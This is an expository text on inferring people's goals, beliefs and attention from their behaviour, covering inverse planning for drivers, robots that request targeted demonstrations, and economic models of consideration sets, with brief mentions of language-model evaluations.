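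Looking time is evidence about both unknowns in the joint posterior. Suppose the demonstrator looks at the gap in maze one for several seconds before going to yellow, and this raises the observer's prior that she notices gaps from 50% to 90%. If he again assumes that she notices them in all three mazes or in none, his final probability that she prefers pink falls from 90.5% to 66%. A long look at the pink goal would instead raise that probability. To use looking time, the observer therefore has to know what she was looking at and how long such a thing usually takes to look at.

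Language models seem to be better at working out what someone believes than at planning from those beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested both on 91 stories with 455 character perspectives. A Claude model recovered the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases but proposed optimal plans in only 309 (67.9%). This corresponds to listing the right construals and then failing at the second step of the computation.

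The failure may have little to do with perspective, though. In a closely related set of 485 cases, reusing the plan that was best in the real world, whatever the character believed, would have been optimal from the character's point of view 96.1% of the time. Most of the model's poor plans were therefore probably due to poor planning, not to a failure to consider the character's beliefs. Such cases are also a poor test of an observer. When true and mistaken beliefs nearly always lead to the same action, a model that ignores beliefs will score well, much as reward-only inference did for the demonstrators who understood notches. Only cases like the pink goal behind the notches can distinguish an observer that accounts for beliefs from one that ignores them.

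Language models can also be the demonstrators. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences together with flaws in how they decide, then predicted held-out choices. The joint model predicted better than one that estimated only preferences, and better than one that fixed preferences at their intended values and estimated only the flaws. These flaws are not construals, so the result supports joint estimation in general rather than joint estimation of goals and construals. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee that the inferred preferences are correct.

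An observer can also learn more about an agent's goal by choosing the next task. After seeing her choose yellow once in a maze with a gap, he would learn almost nothing about her preference from another maze of that kind, but he could be nearly certain of it after a maze with both goals in the open. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) automates a similar choice for a simulated robot arm. The robot starts with ten demonstrations that leave it unsure how much the person cares about some features of the task, such as those involving a laptop or a cup of coffee. It identifies the features most likely to be underspecified and requests up to five more demonstrations aimed at them. It recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than when it chose the features at random.

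That robot's problem is easier than the one in the mazes, because its simulated human already takes the relevant features into account. The first demonstrations failed to show this. In the mazes, asking a person to demonstrate what she does about gaps would tell her that there are gaps. Her next path would then show which goal she wants once she knows the way, but the observer could no longer see whether she would have noticed the gap unprompted.

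## Can an observer estimate what a person tends to overlook?

An observer who already knows what someone wants can instead infer what she overlooks. Driver-assistance software is roughly in this position, since it can assume that a driver wants to arrive without hitting anything. If the driver goes over a patch of ice next to some parked cars, she probably didn't take the ice into account. Knowing whether she tends to overlook ice in general would be more useful, because it would help predict what she does on the next icy road.

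Banerjee and colleagues call this problem attention-aware inverse planning. The observer estimates the person's attentional biases, which are the kinds of object she tends to notice or ignore. He knows the rewards, so he doesn't have to infer her goal as he did in the mazes with notched blocks.

### Adding a bias to the choice of construal

In value-guided construal, the probability of a construal depends on its value of representation (VOR), its usefulness minus the effort of holding it in mind. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias H to this value:

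$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)\big), \qquad H_\lambda(s,C) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(s,C)$$

C is the set of objects in the construal and s is the situation at the start of the trip. Each φ counts the objects of one kind in the construal, such as visible patches of ice, and λ is the driver's weight for that kind. A positive weight for ice makes her more likely to notice it than its usefulness alone would, and a negative weight makes her less likely. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one.

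The weights are on the same scale as the rewards. If noticing an object would save the driver g points, the odds that she notices it are exp(g − 1 + λ), where λ is the object's weight and the 1 is the effort of representing it. A weight of −10 therefore cancels out ten points of savings. In one scene of the toy driving world, a driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over one patch but steers round another near the parked cars, while a driver with a weight of −100 drives over both.

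As in the mazes, the observer can't see which construal she formed, so he adds up the possibilities:

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first factor, which is new, is the probability that a driver with weights λ would form the construal. Her trajectory on one trip is ζ. The observer multiplies the results for all her trips and picks the weights that maximize the product. The driver may form a new construal on every trip, but her weights stay the same, so each trip adds to the evidence about them.

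### Which biases show up in behaviour

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in the toy world, where the car moves up a grid. Each move loses one or two points, reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. The researchers gave each driver random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but those for parked cars poorly.

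The researchers' explanation is that noticing a parked car is useful enough to outweigh the bias. To see roughly how large the difference is, suppose that the driver loses two extra points by steering around any object, and that half of all slips on a certain patch of ice would send her into a parked car. The ice makes the car slip 40% of the time, so driving over it carries a 20% chance of a crash. A crash leaves her about 200 points worse off, because she loses 100 and also misses the 100 for arriving.

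| Object on the direct route | Points saved by noticing it | Weight at which she notices it half the time | With a weight of −20 | With a weight of −45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 8 | −7 | Hits the cone | Hits the cone |
| Ice next to a parked car | 38 | −37 | Avoids the ice | Drives over the ice |
| Parked car | 198 | −197 | Avoids the car | Avoids the car |

The observer can use the ice to tell a driver with a weight of −20 from one with a weight of −45, and the cone to tell both from an unbiased driver. The parked car doesn't help with either comparison, because a weight would have to be near −197 to make any difference, and none of the simulated weights was below −50. A parked car well away from the route doesn't help either, because a driver with a negative weight will leave it out of her construal but would have driven the same way if she had noticed it. To estimate a driver's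 weight for parked cars, the observer needs scenes in which ignoring a parked car loses the driver an intermediate number of points.

Each scene also shows little more than whether her weight is above or below a threshold. If she hits the cone, the observer learns that her weight for cones is probably below −7, but not whether it is −15 or −45. He can narrow it down only by watching her in scenes with different stakes, so a hundred trips past similar cones may be less informative than ten trips past objects that vary in how much they matter.

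The biases hardest to detect are the ones that rarely affect what the driver does, but this is true only if drivers allocate attention as well as the model assumes, noticing things more reliably the more dangerous it would be to miss them. Suppose a real driver fails to notice one object in a hundred, whatever it is. To give her a 1% chance of missing the parked car in the table, the model needs a weight of about −192. With that weight, she would practically never notice a parked car if avoiding it were worth only 100 points. The model can therefore represent a driver who ignores minor hazards, but not one who occasionally misses hazards regardless of how serious they are.

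### Can a reward explain the same driving?

Standard IRL assumes that the driver knows about the ice, but it might still predict her behaviour well if it finds a suitable reward. For example, an agent that enjoys driving on ice might take the same routes as one that overlooks it. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scene in which this fails and found one with two patches of ice between traffic cones. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and zero for parked cars.

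They then gave IRL the true rewards and let it add a bonus for ice. In the fullest version, it could also fit a separate bonus for ice between cones, two kinds of random error (one that makes worse actions less likely and one that picks any action at random) and a discount rate. Even then, the fitted agent mostly crossed the first patch and avoided the second, while the original driver crossed the two about equally often. The fitted agent was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

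The fitted agent probably does badly because it still plans for the chance of slipping on ice, while the original driver planned as though the car would go straight. A bonus can make an icy patch worth the risk, but it doesn't make the agent ignore that risk when it plans.

A single scene is enough to refute the claim that IRL can always imitate a driver with limited attention by fitting a reward of this kind. It doesn't show how often IRL fails, especially since the researchers chose the scene to demonstrate a failure, although they say such scenes aren't hard to find. Attention-aware inverse planning had an unfair advantage in the comparison because its own model generated the data. The researchers included the method to show the best fit anyone could expect.

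A more flexible reward would also fit the driver's actions better. The observer could give every action in every square its own reward, equal to the logarithm of how often the driver took that action there. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 1 that ignored future rewards would then choose each action exactly as often as she did. But those rewards would only describe what she did in that scene and would predict nothing about the next one, whereas a weight for ice applies to any scene with ice. The strongest test would therefore be to fit both models on some scenes and compare their predictions on others. Banerjee and colleagues compared them only on the scene they had fitted.

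### Hiding objects from a trained driver

A computer can work out the best plan for every construal in the toy world, but not in real traffic, where positions and speeds vary continuously and a scene with 15 other vehicles has 32,768 possible construals. Banerjee and colleagues avoid planning from scratch by using a single driving policy, already trained by reinforcement learning to handle many scenes. They delete some vehicles from the policy's input and run it to see how someone who hadn't noticed those vehicles would drive.

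A highway scene illustrates this. When the policy receives information about every vehicle, it steers around a slower one ahead. It does much the same when that slower vehicle is the only one in its input. When its input contains only a vehicle behind it, which doesn't affect the route, it heads straight for its destination and crashes.

The researchers used this method on ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic:

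1. For each scene, list every construal that contains exactly one other vehicle.
2. Run the policy 40 times with only that vehicle in its input, while the real scene plays out with all of them, and average the reward.
3. Combine this average with a simulated driver's weights to get the probability that she forms each construal.
4. Draw eight construals per scene, record how the policy drives with each one, and estimate the weights from the recordings.

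The biases here concerned how vehicles move rather than what kind of object they are. One weight depended on how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, another on how much its direction of travel differed from the driver's, and a third on whether it was getting closer. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights, and the method reliably recovered all three.

The method also required little computing time. Testing all 166 construals took an hour on one graphics processor, and estimating a set of weights from 80 trips took about three and a half minutes on a laptop. Training a general driving policy takes up to a day, but it only has to be done once, and the simulator used here already included one.

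Each trip lasted nine seconds, so the 80 trips amount to 12 minutes of driving. The researchers tried using between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving and found that the estimates stopped improving much after about 12. Twelve minutes of ordinary driving would probably reveal much less, because the researchers had picked scenes in which the driver had to merge, change lanes or give way, and overlooking certain vehicles could cause a crash. Each simulated driver also went through every scene eight times, which no real driver does.

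Limiting each construal to one vehicle made the problem smaller still, since a scene of 15 vehicles then has only 15 construals. But it also means that every construal takes the same effort to hold in mind, so effort doesn't affect which one a driver picks. The study therefore shows that an observer can recover biases in which vehicle a driver watches, but it doesn't test whether the observer can do so when the driver is also deciding how many to watch.

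Deleting objects works well for ice or cars because someone who overlooks them acts as though they weren't there. It works less well for the woman who pictured the gap in the wall as solid. To simulate her, the observer would need a policy whose input includes the gap as a separate item he could delete.

### From simulated drivers to people

All the drivers in both studies were simulated, and the observer interpreted their behaviour with the same model that generated it. In the traffic study, the observer even assumed the same driving policy that the drivers used. This is a sensible first test, because a method that can't recover weights from behaviour its own model generated won't recover them from people. But real drivers brake, steer and misjudge distances in their own ways, and an observer who assumes a standard driving policy might mistake those habits for biases in attention.

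The observer also had the true rewards and the right list of biases. An observer watching a real driver might have to infer rewards and biases together. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with enough data could learn the list of biases itself, although the weights would then be harder to interpret.

Finally, each simulated driver kept one construal for the whole trip. Suppose a real driver overlooks the ice until she is nearly on it and then swerves. No single construal explains both actions, because she approached as if the ice weren't there and then swerved to avoid it. The formula has to treat either the approach or the swerve as a mistake. Such trips are probably common, given Chen and colleagues' evidence that people add objects to their construals as they go. Banerjee and colleagues describe modeling construals that change as an important next step.

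### Asking about what the demonstrator neglected

A robot learning a task from demonstrations doesn't know the rewards, so it can't tell directly which details the person should have attended to. Suppose someone guides a robot's arm to teach it to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too focused on the cup to think about the laptop.

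*Robots That Know What to Ask* represents this with a separate rationality parameter for each feature of the task:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here φ measures a feature of the movement τ, such as its distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how carefully she attended to it. If either θ or β is zero, the feature has no effect on her demonstrations. The demonstrations alone can't show which of the two is zero, so the robot has to ask. It does so in four steps:

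1. Ask a language model, GPT-5.2 in this study, which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drop the rest.
2. Measure how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, and compare this with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to it. High variation suggests neglect.
3. Name the neglected feature, for example by telling the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and request new demonstrations that focus on it.
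4. Estimate θ from all the demonstrations together, using a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones.

Unlike value-guided construal, this model doesn't explain why people neglect a feature. It assumes a structured limit without assuming that people allocate their attention well, so it can also represent someone who neglects the most important feature. Its main weakness is the first step, where a language model's representation of a typical person determines what the robot may ask about. If someone has an unusual reason to keep the cup away from an apple, the robot will exclude the apple from consideration and never ask about it.

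The researchers tested the requests on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing how it would currently do the task, or by naming the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot's earlier training had neglected the distance to a person in one task and the laptop in the other. The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test how well it detects neglect in real people.

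The score measured how good the robot's preferred movements were after the new demonstrations, from 0 for the worst available movement to 1 for the best. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current behaviour.

These differences are statistically significant but small, and they depend on the fourth step. When the researchers treated every feature in every demonstration as equally reliable, the score in the condition with a named feature fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the adjusted β values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from knowing what people were attending to, with only weak evidence that the request improved their demonstrations. However, assuming that people focused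 on a feature is well justified only if the robot has named it.

The request changed what people did. When the robot asked about the distance to a person, participants' distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as with no guidance, presumably because they had stopped focusing on it. Some also misunderstood the request. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before. Participants didn't find the task less demanding when the robot named a feature, and only five of the 12 preferred that condition.

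### Comparing instead of demonstrating

Someone who had trouble attending to everything at once in one demonstration may have the same trouble in another. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which one she prefers. It keeps what it learned about the features she attended to, discards what it learned about the ones she neglected, and assumes that features the language model judged irrelevant matter little. It then picks the pair of movements it expects to learn the most from. Since it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, it tends to pick movements that differ in those.

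In simulation, this method did 13.0% better after five questions than a standard method that kept everything from the demonstrations, and 11.3% better after ten. The researchers also tested it with 12 people. They used simulated demonstrations that neglected one feature, and gave the robot the correct feature to ask about. Discarding the misleading evidence and telling people which feature to focus on each improved what the robot learned, and doing both improved it most. Telling people what to focus on also reduced their reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

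However, if people compare two movements only by their distance from the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that directed attention to that feature improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.

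## When an agent passes over a better option, was it unknown, unnoticed or unwanted?

Banerjee and colleagues' observer could conclude that a driver took an icy shortcut through inattention because he already knew what she wanted. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants has more explanations to consider. Suppose a woman drives past a $6 car park every weekday and parks in an $8 garage. She may not know the car park exists. She may know about it but not think of it on the way to work. Or she may have decided that saving $2 isn't worth the longer walk to her office.

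Ignorance means that the option is absent from her beliefs about what she could do. Inattention means that she knows about the option but leaves it out of the plan she is making now. Indifference means that she considers the option and doesn't value it enough to take it. (Economists usually call someone indifferent who likes two options equally. Here the word covers anyone who has considered an option and turned it down.)

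Even if we infer her construal, we can't tell whether she didn't know about the car park or didn't think of it, because her plan leaves it out either way. In the mazes with notched blocks, someone who had never learned that notches let her through would take the same path as someone who knew this but didn't think of it.

### One omission, three explanations

A driver uses the car park only if she knows about it, thinks of it and prefers it:

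$$P(\text{uses it}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{considers} \mid \text{knows}) \times P(\text{prefers} \mid \text{considers})$$

Suppose a tenth of the drivers who could save money at the car park use it on a given day. Many combinations of the three factors multiply to a tenth. The table lists four of them. For each, it shows the share of these drivers who would use the car park after a leaflet told everyone about it once, and the share who would use it if they also got a reminder on every trip.

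| Know about it | Consider it, if they know | Prefer it, if they consider it | Use it now | After the leaflet | After the leaflet and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A driver who doesn't know about the cheaper option needs to be told once, while one who knows about it but doesn't think of it needs a reminder at the right moment, perhaps every morning. A driver who doesn't want it needs no help. If navigation software rerouted her to save $2, she would have to take a walk she had already turned down.

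The explanations also imply different things about what she wants. If she doesn't know about the car park, or overlooks it out of habit, her choice of the garage is no evidence of which she would prefer. But if she allocates her attention well, overlooking the car park is weak evidence that she has little to gain there, since she would probably have thought of it if it could save her a lot. Only indifference shows that she ranks the garage higher.

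### A sign and a price rise

An observer can learn more by changing something and watching how the driver responds. Suppose he gives ignorance, inattention and indifference a probability of one third each, and then somebody puts up a conspicuous sign for the car park. He thinks the sign would get an ignorant driver to start using the car park with probability 0.8, an inattentive one with probability 0.8 and an indifferent one with probability 0.1. If she does start using it, Bayes' rule divides each of these numbers by their sum, 1.7, which gives ignorance and inattention 47% each and indifference 6%.

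Now suppose there is no sign, but the garage raises its price to $16, so the gap grows from $2 to $10. If the driver is inattentive and notices the new price, she only has to remember the car park, so he expects her to switch with probability 0.7. If she is ignorant, she would have to go looking for somewhere else and happen to find the car park, which he gives a probability of 0.1. If she is indifferent, she may decide that saving $10 is worth the walk, which he gives a probability of 0.3.

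| What the observer sees | Ignorance | Inattention | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| She switches after the sign goes up | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| She stays in the garage despite the sign | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| She switches after the price rise | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| She stays in the garage despite the price rise | 47% | 16% | 37% |

The sign is a good test for indifference, but it can't distinguish ignorance from inattention, because it removes both. The price rise can distinguish them, and he can combine the two tests if the price rise comes first. If she stays in the garage through the price rise, the price returns to $8, and she then switches when the sign goes up, the probability is 70% for ignorance, 23% for inattention and 7% for indifference. These figures assume that, under each explanation, her response to one test doesn't affect her response to the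 other. If the sign goes up first, she knows about the car park from then on, and he can no longer find out whether she knew about it before.

Another drawback of the price rise is that it changes what she has reason to want. An indifferent driver who switches when the gap is $10 may still have been right to stay in the garage when it was $2.

### Other ways to tell

Several other tests work on the same principle. Each changes one thing that matters under some of the explanations and not under others.

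| Test | If she is ignorant | If she is inattentive | If she is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her about the car park | Switches, and keeps using it | Switches, but may lapse | Stays in the garage |
| Highlight what she knows, by asking her to list nearby car parks before she sets off | Can't name it | Names it, and may switch | Names it, and stays in the garage |
| Raise the stakes | Switches only if she searches and finds it | Is more likely to think of it | Switches if the saving now outweighs the walk |
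| Reduce the load on her, for instance with a quiet road and time to spare | Little change | Is more likely to think of it | Little change |
| Watch where she searches | Looks around, and takes it once she finds it | Doesn't look at it | Looks at its price and drives on |
| Close the car park and watch for a change in where she parks | No change | No change | Usually no change, but a change would show that she had considered it |

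Telling people about an option or highlighting it can also influence what they do for reasons other than knowledge or attention. A driver might take a sign as a recommendation, much as some participants in *Robots That Know What to Ask* kept well away from the laptop once the robot had asked about it. This is one reason for the observer to allow a 10% chance that the sign persuades an indifferent driver.

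Unlike the other tests, telling her about the better option can help her even if the result is ambiguous. An observer who only wants to save her money can put up the sign without knowing whether she is ignorant or inattentive. He does need to know which she is before deciding whether he can take the sign down.

### When inattention doesn't respond to stakes

The price test assumes that an inattentive driver becomes more attentive when she has more to gain. Value-guided construal makes the same assumption, as does any model in which people allocate their attention well. If her inattention is a fixed habit, the probability that she switches after the price rise might be only 0.1, the same as if she were ignorant. A switch would then make indifference the leading explanation instead of inattention, with a probability of 60%, compared with 20% each for ignorance and inattention. If the observer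 gives even odds to a fixed habit and a responsive one, he should use the average of their switching probabilities, 0.4, and his probability for inattention after a switch is 50%.

The pruning that Huys and colleagues found may be such a habit. If people need practice to adjust their thinking to the stakes, a driver new to the city may also respond less to the stakes than one who has commuted there for years.

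The assumption also fails if she never learns that the stakes have changed. She sees the garage's price every morning, so a rise there can prompt her to think again. But if the gap grows because the car park cuts its price, the new price is on a board she doesn't look at, so she will carry on as before, however readily her attention responds to stakes. Economists have used this asymmetry to estimate how many customers are paying attention.

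### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer who suspects ignorance can infer the agent's beliefs along with its goals. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), the agent is a student choosing lunch from Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. The campus has only two parking spots for the three trucks. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

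The researchers' model reaches this conclusion by inverting a planner that acts on beliefs, which may be false. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans efficiently given those beliefs:

$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

S is the situation, P is what the student sees in it, D is his desires and A is what he does. B stands for his beliefs, B₀ before he looks and B₁ after. If we read the right-hand side from the end, the observer starts with prior probabilities for the student's beliefs and desires, then asks what the student would see, what he would believe after seeing it, and how likely he would be to act as he did.

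In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenes that varied the layout, the trucks and the path. Across the 73 scenes analysed, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. Assuming full knowledge made the inferences about desires worse too. An observer makes the same mistake when he assumes that a driver who didn't know about a better option didn't care about it.

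The evidence is weaker for some details. A simple formula based on which way the student moved predicted the belief ratings about as well as the model did (0.77), but it did worse on desires (0.62). The model's success with desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within a type, the model didn't predict which scenes would get higher desire ratings.

In a second experiment, people couldn't see where three food carts were and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for the version with full knowledge and 0.61 for the movement formula, so the movement formula isn't enough to explain these answers.

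This model leaves out inattention because everything in the student's line of sight enters his beliefs. If he walked past a Mexican truck in plain view, under this model that would mean he wanted something else more or made a random error.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models temptation as well as false beliefs. Its agents may discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how steeply they discount. With k = 1 and delays in days, such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the 30th day, the agent switches to preferring the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

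The algorithm jointly infers an agent's beliefs, her utilities, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated (or doesn't discount at all) and how random her choices are. It computes the probability of each combination given the path she took.

One of their examples resembles the driver and the car park. An agent walking towards a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way, though she could have reached another branch of the same shop sooner. A naive agent would do this if she set out for the café and gave in to temptation. But this agent may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may prefer the branch she went to.

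In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In the second, people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, 31 for this path and 40 for another, in which the agent took a long way round to the café. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location", and another that the agent might enjoy the second shop more. For both paths, the three explanations that the algorithm scored highest were also the three that people mentioned most. So when people know less about the agent, they treat ignorance and preference as competing explanations of the same omission.

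The third experiment asked which place people think an agent prefers when she chooses the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 59% that she prefers the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. Of the 50 participants, 54% also judged that she prefers the café. That is 27 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, although Evans and colleagues count it as agreement with the algorithm. The result still suggests that many participants weren't just counting visits.

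Neither study includes an agent who knows that the nearer shop is open but doesn't think of it. An observer using either model would have to conclude that she doesn't know it is open or that she prefers the other shop. If he concluded that she didn't know, he would tell her it was open, which she already knew. The reminder might still help her today, but he would wrongly expect it to help her next week.

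### Choices that change when an option disappears

Economists have approached the problem through the consideration set, a marketing term for the options a person compares before choosing. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) ask what an observer can infer from someone's choices alone if she always takes the best option in her consideration set. Without further assumptions he can infer nothing, because she might have considered only the option she took.

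They add one assumption. If she isn't considering an option, removing it doesn't change which options she considers. Writing Γ(S) for the options she considers when S is available,

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

Suppose an agent picks *a* from a set that includes *x*, and picks something else once *x* is gone. If she hadn't been considering *x*, she would have faced the same comparison both times and made the same choice. She must therefore have been considering *x*, and since she picked *a* anyway, she prefers *a* to *x*. So if she ever picks *x* while *a* is available, she isn't considering *a*.

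Suppose three car parks, Market, Station and River, are sometimes closed. The driver's choices in the table look inconsistent because she picks Market over Station, Station over River and River over Market.

| Open | She picks | If she likes River best, then Market, then Station | If she likes Market best, then Station, then River |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Market | She overlooks River | She considers all three |
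| Market and Station | Market | She considers both | She considers both |
| Station and River | Station | She overlooks River | She considers both |
| Market and River | River | She considers both | She overlooks Market |

Closing Station changes her choice from Market to River, so she had been considering Station and prefers Market to it. Both rankings in the table place Market above Station, but River is her favourite in one and her least favourite in the other. The observer can therefore tell that Station was unwanted, but not whether River was unnoticed or unwanted.

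The method can sometimes reveal a preference that an agent's direct choices contradict. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket that puts products Y and Z in its first aisle whenever they are in stock. The aisle holds two products. If Y sells out, X takes its place, and if Z sells out as well, a fourth product, T, joins X. A shopper who visits only this aisle buys Z when everything is in stock, X when Y has sold out, and T when both Y and Z have. Her choice changes when Y disappears, so she prefers Z to Y. It changes again when Z disappears too, so she prefers X to Z, and therefore X to Y. But when Y is in stock, X is in an aisle she doesn't visit, so she never buys it then, and an observer who counted purchases would conclude that she likes Y better.

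Applying the theory requires data on one person's choices from many different sets of options, and her ranking has to stay the same throughout. The data can also show that the theory doesn't describe her, if her changes of choice imply that she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

This test may not help with the woman who parks in the same garage every day. If closing the other car parks never changes her choice, she may have considered them all and preferred the garage, or she may never think of parking anywhere else. The test also can't separate ignorance from inattention. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that the assumption holds both for someone who is unaware of an option without realising it and for someone who decides what to consider by weighing costs against benefits. It fails if people notice a product more easily when the shelf is less crowded, because removing a product that someone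 had ignored could then draw attention to the one beside it and change the choice.

### Options that come to mind only sometimes

People's choices vary from day to day, and the variation is useful evidence. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person considers each option a with some fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best of those considered. The chance of picking a is the chance that she considers it and doesn't consider anything better:

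$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A:\, b \succ a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

A is the set of available options, and b ≻ a means that the agent prefers b to a. If she considers none of these options, she picks none, and perhaps parks on the street.

Suppose the driver uses the $6 car park on 20% of days, the garage on 72% and the street on 8%. She might prefer the car park but rarely think of it, or consider it often and prefer the garage. Both explanations can fit these figures exactly, but they predict different choices when the car park or the garage is closed.

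| | Prefers the car park; considers it on 20% of days and the garage on 90% | Prefers the garage; considers it on 72% of days and the car park on 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Both open: uses the car park | 20% | 20% |
| Both open: uses the garage | 72% | 72% |
| Garage closed: uses the car park | 20% | 71% |
| Car park closed: uses the garage | 90% | 72% |

Removing an option makes the agent pick worse options more often but doesn't affect how often she picks better ones, because she would never have chosen the removed option over a better one she had considered. An observer can therefore infer her ranking from which options she picks more often after each removal.

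He can also calculate the probability that she considers each option, as Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show in an earlier draft. With three options, he looks at how often she picks none of them when two are available:

$$\gamma(a) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{p(\text{none}, \{a,b\})\; p(\text{none}, \{a,c\})}{p(\text{none}, \{b,c\})}}$$

The formula works because she picks neither a nor b only when she considers neither, which has probability (1 − γ(a))(1 − γ(b)). Multiplying the probabilities for the two pairs that include a, then dividing by the probability for the pair that doesn't, leaves (1 − γ(a))². Suppose she parks on the street on 8% of days when the car park and the garage are open, 40% when the car park and a third site are open, and 5% when the garage and the third site are open. Then (1 − γ(a))² is 0.08 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 0.64, so 1 − γ(a) is 0.8 and she considers the car park on 20% of days.

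This requires a long record of one person's choices from varying sets, but it recovers the whole ranking, which the test based on single changes of choice does not. An individual's record can also help to rule out ignorance. A driver who uses the car park one day in five must know that it exists, whereas in data pooled across drivers, the same 20% might mean that only one driver in five has heard of it.

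The fixed probabilities are a strong assumption. They imply that she is no more likely to think of the car park when the garage doubles its price, so the model describes a structured limit on attention but does not let attention adjust to the stakes.

### Customers who respond to one price and not the other

Shops and insurers can rarely remove options to see what happens, but prices vary all the time. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use the fact that if everyone compared every option, prices would affect choices only through the differences between them. A $1 rise at the garage would then move as many drivers to the car park as a $1 cut at the car park.

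Suppose only 30% of drivers compare the two, and 60% of those choose the car park, so 18% of all drivers use it. If the car park cuts its price by $1, perhaps 70% of those who compare choose it, and its share rises to 21%. If the garage raises its price by $1 instead, the price difference is the same, so again 70% of those who compare choose the car park. But the higher price also prompts more drivers to compare, say 50%, and the car park's share rises to 35%. An observer who sees only the shares can divide 35 by 21 and conclude that the garage's price rise made two thirds more drivers compare.

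For small changes in price, the general formula is

$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

Here μ is the share of customers who compare, p₀ and s₀ are the price and market share of the default that people choose without thinking, and p_j and s_j are those of an alternative. If everyone compares, the two terms in the bracket are equal and cancel. If some don't, the alternative's share also depends on how the default's price affects μ, and only this effect remains in the bracket.

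The formula gives only the change in attention. To find its level, the observer needs another assumption, for example that everybody compares the options once the default becomes expensive enough. He also needs data on market shares from many places or periods with different prices. He must also assume that a dollar matters equally whichever option a customer spends it on, and that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to those on taste.

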